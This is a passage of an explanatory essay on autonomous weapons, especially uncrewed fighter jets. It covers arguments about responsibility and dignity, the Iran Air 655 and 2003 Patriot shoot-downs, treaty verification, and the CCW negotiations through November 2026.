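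Criminal responsibility would still be hard to establish in practice, because a court normally needs proof that a particular person acted with intent or recklessness, and many people share the work on an agent. Suppose a jet shoots down an airliner. The commander relied on a test report, the testers relied on a simulator, and the simulator's builders relied on published data about airliners' radar echoes. Each may have been slightly careless without being reckless. A law could name one officer who must answer for each deployment and make the state compensate victims regardless of who was at fault. The families would then get money and an explanation, but an officer blamed for a fault she could not have found would suffer the unfairness that Sparrow describes.

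### Whether a machine's lawful killing wrongs its victim

Sparrow thinks something may be wrong even when the machine picks a lawful target and nobody else is hurt. He builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, with an attitude he could recognise as directed at him. When an autonomous weapon selects a soldier because he matches a profile, in some sense no one has decided whether he should live or die. Nobody has considered whether he in particular had a right to be spared.

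Sparrow admits that this argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, a human did intend the death, and the objection is then to what the choice of weapon expresses. That depends partly on convention, much as societies differ over what counts as respect for the dead. He thinks such conventions matter enough to justify a ban. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to him under the same title, calls the contrast with accepted weapons illusory, since a gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it either.

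The reply is persuasive in air combat. A pilot who fires from 60 kilometres away attacks a radar contact and knows nothing about the person flying it. Approving the shot after a three-second glance at an icon shows the enemy pilot little more respect than letting software select the same contact. The dignity argument is stronger against a drone that hunts individuals, because a soldier on the ground might have shown a human observer that he was wounded or surrendering. Even there, the argument supports paying close attention to the target rather than merely having a person press the button.

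### Unpredictable software and repeated errors

A weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military target is unlawful in all circumstances. The ICRC says this includes any autonomous weapon whose behaviour its users can't understand, predict or explain. It has particular doubts about software that keeps learning after an attack begins, and similar doubts about complex swarms, which can behave in ways that nobody designed. In 2023 the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC jointly called the control of autonomous weapons by machine learning "an unacceptably dangerous proposition", according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They said the software "writes itself" and is fundamentally unpredictable.

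"Unpredictable" is too broad a description of the agents in the 2020 contest, which learned beforehand in a simulator and stayed fixed during the fights. A fixed network gives practically the same command whenever it receives the same inputs. It is unpredictable in a narrower sense because nobody can test it on every possible input, which is also true of a language model.

When every jet in a fleet carries the same agent, they share a weakness that can also stay hidden for a long time. Suppose 100 crews each have a 1 percent chance per day of attacking the wrong aircraft, independently of one another. On average there is one such attack a day, and the chance that all 100 crews make the mistake on the same day is practically zero. Now suppose 100 jets carry the same agent, which fails only under a new kind of jamming that occurs on one day in 100. The average is still one wrong attack a day,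 but the fleet could go 99 days without a mistake, which would look like a convincing safety record, before every jet attacks the wrong aircraft on the same day.

Shared software is also easier to correct, since one fix repairs every jet, while 100 crews would each need retraining. An air force could limit the damage from a shared flaw by flying different suppliers' agents in the same formation, though it would have to test them all.

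### Arkin's case for the machine

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that people are a poor standard of lawful conduct. He cites a 2006 American military survey of troops in Iraq. About 10 percent of the soldiers and marines reported hitting or kicking noncombatants or damaging Iraqi property when it was not necessary. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people.

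A machine need not feel anger or fear. It also need not protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence where a frightened soldier would shoot first. Arkin adds that machines can combine data from more sensors than a person can, need not distort new information to fit earlier expectations, and could report crimes by the soldiers beside them.

The survey shows that people often fall short, but not that a machine would do better. It also covered ground troops living among civilians, whose temptations differ from a fighter pilot's. Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed. He listed unsolved problems, including how to turn the law into rules a machine can use and how to recognise combatants.

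Sparrow argues that a weapon isn't acceptable just because it does better than the average human. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians can't excuse himself by showing that others usually kill three. Sparrow is right about the soldier, but a commander who must choose between two ways of defending a city has a strong reason to use the autonomous one if good evidence shows that it would kill fewer civilians.

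Such evidence would have to come from tests that give human crews and software the same sensor data on the same encounters. These would include airliners, friendly jets with broken identification devices, damaged aircraft trying to surrender, and tricks new to both the crews and the software. Testers would have to count the enemies that the crews and the software wrongly spared as well as their wrongful attacks, because software could avoid breaking the law simply by never firing.

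Tests comparing crews with software would also need many encounters. If crews attack the wrong aircraft 1 percent of the time and software does so 0.5 percent of the time, the usual statistical test needs about 4,700 encounters with crews and another 4,700 with software to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The flights of the X-62A, the Gripen E and the American uncrewed jets did not attempt such a comparison.

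Arkin's point about self-preservation partly applies to combat aircraft. An uncrewed jet could fly close enough to identify a contact by camera, a risk few commanders would ask a pilot to take. But losing a $30 million jet is expensive, and ordering it to fire back when attacked could also lead it to shoot early.

### Why air combat is an easier case

The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, which it says include fighter jets, tanks and warships. An enemy fighter normally stays a lawful target for a whole patrol, unlike a civilian vehicle borrowed for military use. Sparrow agrees that telling military from civilian systems is relatively easy in air-to-air combat. He says software might even do it more reliably than people in a limited area.

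Proportionality still matters, because the wreckage of an aircraft shot down over a town may kill people there. The law also protects a pilot who has parachuted from an aircraft in distress. A crew that wants to surrender in the air has no agreed signal to send. Sparrow discusses a "surrender beacon", which would signal that its owner had stopped fighting, and thinks it more practical for vehicles than for individual soldiers. An enemy could misuse the beacon to escape or to get close, so air forces would need a way to punish false signals.

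The bigger problem is working out an aircraft's legal category from a radar echo. A rule that allows attacks only on fighters protects an airliner only if the weapon, or the person supervising it, can tell the two apart.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radar and computers, was tracking the airliner.

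The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew misinterpreted the computer's data and concluded that the plane was descending at a fighter's speed. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which destroyed it nine miles away. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that, according to leaked findings, Navy investigators blamed the sailors and not Aegis.

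The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* makes that verdict look too simple. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and Rogers knew the airliner as 4474. But the system had matched the airliner with a track from USS Sides, a nearby American frigate, and now listed it under the number that ship was using, 4131. It had given 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner was approaching at 360 knots. The computer had measured both aircraft correctly, but its numbering made it easy to ask about the wrong one.

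The wrong answer may not have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the report of a descent came after Rogers had received permission to fire and only 20 to 30 seconds before he did. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe also said that without a crewman's report of a military identification signal, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile". Under that label, the airliner had to prove it was harmless, and it did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

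David Carlson, the captain of Sides, deferred to the machine. He saw that the contact was climbing and giving off none of an F-14's electronic emissions, and he correctly judged it to be an airliner. But he assumed that the more advanced Aegis radar gave Vincennes a better picture than his own, so he did not pass his judgement on to Vincennes's captain.

Arkin cites the attack on the airliner as an argument for machines, because people under stress may ignore whatever doesn't fit the attack they expect. Software that read the airliner's altitude directly would probably not have mistaken a climb for a dive. But it would still have fired if its orders were to attack any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within ten miles.

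The case also bears on blame, because it shows that many deaths can go unpunished even when no autonomous weapon is involved. People made the decisions that led to the shot. Yet in its *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the U.S. Department of Defense approved the findings and called for the withdrawal of an administrative censure. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

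### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. On 23 March a battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence reported the following year, after an inquiry, that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system's criteria for identifying such missiles were broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's friend-or-foe device did not respond, probably because of a power failure.

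The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They lacked the communications equipment that would have given them the wider air picture, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, and the inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Headquarters told the crew to bring the launchers to ready, but nobody ordered them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and the missiles hit the F/A-18.

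The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It compared about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties with nine attacking missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. Even if the system misidentified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time. The board noted that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation is the greater danger.

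The Tornado case shows that a person's approval can add little. The Patriot crew were in the loop, but they had no evidence beyond what the system gave them. A second opinion helps most when it draws on another source, such as a radar aircraft. Sparrow raised the same problem in 2007, when he described research on software that would label each contact on a pilot's display as friend or foe. He asked whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if the label was wrong.

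### One patrol under different rules

Suppose four uncrewed jets patrol a strait 200 kilometres wide for three hours, with orders to attack enemy fighters of one type. An airline route crosses the strait. An operator supervises the jets over a radio link that the enemy may jam.

| Form of restraint | What it would forbid on this patrol | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Jets whose users can't explain or predict their attacks | The patrol, with well-understood software |
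| Ban on weapons that target people | Attacks on a pilot who has bailed out or on soldiers below | Attacks on fighters, even with pilots inside |
| Only targets that are military by nature | An attack on a civilian airliner hired to carry troops | Attacks on fighters |
| Limits on place and duration | The patrol as planned, because of the airline route | A shorter patrol in closed airspace |
| Supervision with the power to stop | Attacks while the link is jammed | Attacks that the operator could stop but doesn't |
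| Human approval of each attack | Any shot without approval, even in self-defence | Searching, manoeuvring and acting as a decoy |
| Testing standards | The patrol, until the jets pass | The patrol, once they have passed |

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends banning some autonomous weapons outright and, for the rest, combining human supervision with limits on targets, place, duration and scale. It does not ask for human approval of each attack. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, also wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others.

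For air combat, limits on where and for how long autonomous aircraft may operate seem to offer the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. If no airliner is in the area, neither a software fault nor a tired operator can kill its passengers. But closing the strait would disrupt air travel, and an enemy could shelter outside the permitted area. The limits also wouldn't protect friendly jets or prevent a mistaken shot from starting a war.

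Requiring human approval for each attack could protect both, but it would prevent a jet from attacking once it lost its communications link. Approval also protects less than it appears to if the operator has only a minute to decide and no independent source of information. A useful rule would therefore specify what the operator must be able to check before approving an attack.

The effect of a ban on unpredictable weapons depends on how much predictability it requires. If the treaty doesn't specify this, each air force can declare its own jets predictable enough. A testing standard could set a maximum rate of wrongful attacks. For example, about 3,000 realistic, independent trials without a wrongful attack would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was below one in 1,000 trials. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials, so the treaty would also have to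 limit the jets to such conditions.

As a precedent for restraint, the ICRC points to the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before any army had fielded them. It is encouraging but not very close, because armies could easily do without blinding lasers, while several air forces are planning around uncrewed jets. A closer precedent is a 1907 convention that required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, much as a rule on supervision would require a jet to hold its fire when its link fails.

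### Checking software that can change overnight

Most of these rules would be hard to verify, since satellites can't see a jet's software. A Fury that waits for a person's approval could start attacking on its own after a software update or a change to a single setting. Hardware can sometimes prove that no one was supervising, as the missing antennas did for the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, but an antenna on a jet doesn't prove that anyone has to approve its shots.

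Inspectors could read the code, but that would reveal the air force's tactics to a rival, and a neural network's connections reveal little about how it will behave. A digital fingerprint would disclose less. The air force would run its software through a mathematical function that turns any file into a short string of characters, then deposit the string with a neutral body. Even a small change to the file produces a different string, so after an incident inspectors could compute the string again from the jet's software and compare the two. A match would show that the software they examined was the declared version, but not that the jet had used it in the attack, that it was safe, or that other jets carried it.

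Air forces could also keep sealed records of who approved each attack, when, and on what data. These records would help assign responsibility and check compliance. But the state that made the attack would hold them, and during a war it would have good reason not to hand them over.

Limits on where and for how long a jet can fly are easier to check, because radar can show both. Two countries could agree to keep armed uncrewed jets out of a strip of airspace and monitor each other's compliance without needing to inspect any software or know whether the jets outside the strip were autonomous.

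A rule can be useful without inspections. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and states apply it through their own lawyers and officers. But if following a rule could make an air force lose a battle, a state needs better evidence that the enemy is following it too. One side could secretly stop requiring human approval overnight, although its rival could do the same soon after noticing. The advantage would last longer if the cheating side had already spent years testing its jets in autonomous mode. Large flight exercises are hard to hide, but much of the testing could take place in simulators, where outsiders would not see it.

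## The treaty talks and their outcome in November 2026

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty consists of a general agreement and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other subjects, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

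Defenders of this rule usually argue that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. A ban that left out the United States, Russia and China would cover few of the uncrewed jets now in development. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch replies that some states have used the rule to block progress.

### Twelve years of talks

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the talks began with informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, and the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, but its members still disagreed about whether a treaty was needed. Reuters reported that Russia, India and the United States were among the states that doubted the need for one at the 2021 Review Conference, which agreed only to keep talking.

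In 2023 the parties narrowed the group's task to writing, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired its 30 days of formal meetings over three years. He combined the proposals into one draft, the "rolling text", and revised it as the talks went on. The draft took what diplomats call a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. By September 2025 a group of states considered the draft good enough to complete the task set in 2023, according to ICT4Peace's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025).

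The final session began on 31 August 2026. The transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show that In den Bosch withdrew a paragraph on 3 September. By Chile's account, it prohibited the manufacture of autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might weaken duties states already had. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum it needed. Norway described it as a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it might not be able to accept anything weaker.

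More cuts followed on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors. They removed the requirement that autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a provision on ethics, and a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch says the text also lost its references to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators find out why a weapon chose a target.

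The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria's public statement a week later partly supports the Post's account. In it, Austria complained of "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had made at the last minute, but did not name the delegations. The United States and Russia were not responsible for every cut, however. The chair had already withdrawn the paragraph on manufacture, and Chile had complained about the treatment of explainability a day earlier.

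The group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, 5 September. The difference probably comes from the chair's proposal to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight while keeping its official date.

### What the group agreed

The elements begin with a working definition. The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to the United Nations transcript, before the group adopted the final paragraph, In den Bosch recorded its members' understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do. He added that the group had rejected proposals to base it on the system's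 purpose or main function. A state therefore can't exclude a weapon by saying it designed the weapon for something else.

The prohibitions mostly restate existing law. They bar states from using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and the UN General Assembly had already said in 2025 that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply. Turkey stated for the record that the word "must" in the elements creates no new duties. In a paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) asked that any future treaty add its proposals to ban targeting people and to limit targets to objects that are military by nature.

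The elements also require human control and judgement, but they don't require a person to approve each attack. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". Turkey said the text does not call for constant direct control and allows a weapon to act, including to protect itself, within limits a person authorised beforehand.

The remaining provisions deal with risk and responsibility. In den Bosch summarised them at a meeting to prepare for the November conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. They require that people be able to understand how a state will use the weapon and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring the weapon to be predictable and reliable, because a commander may understand that a weapon often fails.

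France listed several subjects that the group had left open, including legal reviews of weapons that have changed since their approval, limits on a weapon's power to alter its own mission, testing standards, and how to hold people accountable in practice. The United States also said the group needed more time to decide when a modified weapon requires a new review.

### Would the elements apply to an uncrewed fighter?

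The definition may cover the US Air Force's Fury, although the jet fires only after a person approves the shot. If its software can also find, choose and attack a target without approval, the jet has the capability that In den Bosch described, even if the Air Force never uses it. The Air Force could reply that a jet whose software prevents it from firing without approval lacks the capability until someone changes the software. In den Bosch's explanation supports the broader reading, but it has less authority than the agreed text.

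The definition also depends on who chooses the targets, and In den Bosch drew much the same line on this as the Pentagon's directive. An F-22 pilot who tells the Fury to attack two aircraft she has picked out has chosen a "specific group of targets". If she orders it to attack any fighter of one type, she has chosen only a class, so a jet that can carry out that order meets the definition.

A jet can meet the definition and still be legal. An air force can lawfully use an uncrewed fighter against enemy fighters in airspace closed to civilians, so the prohibitions would not stop it from buying one. The rule on understanding probably wouldn't either, because a commander may know which aircraft the jet will attack, where, and for how long, even though nobody can explain every turn that a neural network makes. Her order before take-off might also count as indirect control, at least on Turkey's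 reading.

The provision on reviewing targets would have mattered more. If it had covered these jets, it would have made the US Air Force's promise of human approval an international standard. Without it, the Air Force could drop the promise and still argue that it was following the elements. American policy is stricter than the elements on software updates because the directive requires a new senior review after large changes. That may not last, since IANS reports that President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026.

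The elements would therefore probably cover the aircraft the United States is now buying, but they would require little that Pentagon policy doesn't already require. They would have more effect on a country without such a policy.

### The vote in New York

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross said 163 states had backed it, according to Anews. The other 30 of the UN's 193 members voted against, abstained or did not vote.

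Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* reports that only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against an earlier General Assembly resolution in December 2024. The Assembly decides by majority, so Russia could not block these resolutions the way it could block a proposal in Geneva. But the resolutions are not binding and cannot require the CCW's parties to start negotiations.

### Five days that ran into a sixth

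The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday, 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on a protocol. They wanted to finish within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian. The United States instead proposed non-binding guidelines, under a plan that would have taken five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

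Russia first objected to the agenda, demanding that observers, such as the Red Cross and campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, but the consensus rule let Russia block the agenda alone, and the opening session broke up. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled on purpose, while the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept.

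On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president because the talks excluded several states that are not parties to the convention. The talks continued through Friday night. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties chose "elaborate", which commits them to less. They reached agreement shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

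The mandate covers 2027 and 2028. The expert group is to develop, by consensus, an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 it is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. A binding protocol is one possibility, but the mandate does not commit the parties to it. A single state can still block a protocol in 2028, as it could in 2026.

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference. He told reporters that the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

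Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. She was disappointed that the procedural disputes had kept the parties from reviewing how well states follow the existing protocols. The ICRC said the parties had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk.

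Nakamitsu's assessment of the group's task is fair. Until 2026 the group could only propose elements of an instrument, and now it has to write the instrument and say what legal form it should take. But the campaigners are right that the main problem remains, because the states that opposed a binding treaty have not agreed to accept one later.

### How many states want a treaty

News reports give very different numbers, mainly because they count different things.

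| States | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | Votes for the First Committee's resolution | Anews, quoting the ICRC |
| Over 100 | States that asked for new law | Antena 3, citing The Guardian |
| More than 95 | States that supported a treaty during the conference | Anews, citing Stop Killer Robots |
| At least 50 | States that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules | IBTimes UK, citing NPR |

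The best estimate is that just under 100 states supported a binding treaty in November. Stop Killer Robots, which gave the most specific count, has an interest in a high number, but The News International also reported "nearly 100". The figure of 163 is too high for this purpose because it counts support for an "instrument", which need not be binding. The campaign's count has grown since August, when Stop Killer Robots (2026) listed just over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, 66 of them parties to the convention.

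Some states are hard to classify. The Guardian put France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, while NPR put them among those that wanted a timetable for binding rules. France took a position somewhere in between in September, when it said the next mandate could be for negotiations but that it would work with others on a version everyone could accept.

### What the main states want, and why

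Russia says that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that it sees no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. It also claims that the weapons can make war less harmful to civilians, and it wants each state to decide how people should control them. A treaty on those terms would restrict almost nothing, because a state could call any arrangement human control. Russia's conduct in November suggests that it wanted to slow the talks as well as shape the text. It has a reason to do so, since it uses drones in Ukraine that find their own targets.

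The United States also relies on existing law, but it has put more work into explaining how that law applies. In September it praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, then asked for several more years of talks, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about what each state does in practice. The technology changes quickly, so a rule based on today's weapons could soon be out of date, but a long, non-binding process would also leave the Air Force free to build its fleet first. At the conference, American diplomats said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control, but the United States still would not agree to a binding treaty.

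China was more open to a protocol. The Guardian counted it among the states that supported one or were willing to accept one, and in September China said it favoured developing rules for new technologies within the convention. But in a 2018 paper for the expert group, China described autonomous weapons as having five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it teaches itself abilities beyond what people expect. An uncrewed jet with a working stop command would not meet that description, so China could support a ban on such weapons and still keep every aircraft it has shown.

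India wants the talks to continue without being rushed. It argues that states face different threats, that rules must not hold back legitimate research, and that autonomous technology should not be stigmatized. It also opposes parallel talks elsewhere, which could produce a treaty over its objections.

Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or could accept one, according to LB.ua, which also cites The Guardian. Ukraine depends heavily on AI-guided drones, but its defence ministry already requires a person to confirm each target, so a protocol with the same requirement would leave most of its drones lawful. The protocol would also restrict Russia's self-targeting drones if Russia joined and complied.

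Austria, Brazil and the other supporters of a treaty reply to Russia and the United States that existing law is too vague for these weapons. Austria fears that without a treaty each country will interpret the law differently. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, also said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. These states also object on moral grounds, for example to letting a machine decide who dies, but those arguments have not persuaded the governments that build the weapons.

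### Lasers in 1995 and landmines in 1997

The CCW has banned a new weapon before. In October 1995 its first Review Conference adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. China had offered such a laser for sale that year, and the United States was developing its own. The Pentagon changed its policy shortly before the conference and dropped a laser programme around the same time. The protocol came into force in July 1998, and China, Russia and eventually the United States joined it.

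The ban was easy to accept partly because it covers only lasers designed to blind. Armies kept the lasers that measure distance and guide bombs, even though these can also damage eyes. The September definition instead depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. That makes it harder to evade, but it also covers many more weapons that armed forces want to keep, which gives those forces more reason to insist on weak rules.

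Countries negotiated the ban on landmines outside the CCW. In May 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada invited every willing government to come back and sign one by the end of 1997. The negotiators could decide by vote, so no single country had a veto. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. More than 160 eventually joined, and they destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join.

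The treaty influenced some countries outside it, and legal trade in the mines almost stopped. But it has had trouble keeping members that feel threatened by a state that never joined. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave because of the danger from Russia, which has laid mines across much of Ukraine.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could follow Canada's example. Stop Killer Robots has suggested negotiating in the General Assembly if the CCW talks fail. Panama has mentioned Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, though adopting the protocol might again require consensus. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions between states.

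A treaty without the largest powers would probably help most with weapons that many countries might buy, such as cheap drones that hunt people. It could discourage companies in member states from making them and banks from financing them. It would do much less to limit uncrewed fighters, because the countries with the largest programmes would be outside it. A member country that expects to fight one of them would also have the same reason to leave as Poland and Finland had.

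A protocol within the CCW could include the largest powers, but it would take longer and probably require less. If the parties adopted one in November 2028 and it took as long to enter into force as the laser protocol did, it would take effect around August 2031. Unlike the laser protocol, it would then have to restrict weapons already in service, including the US Air Force's uncrewed jets if production stays on schedule.
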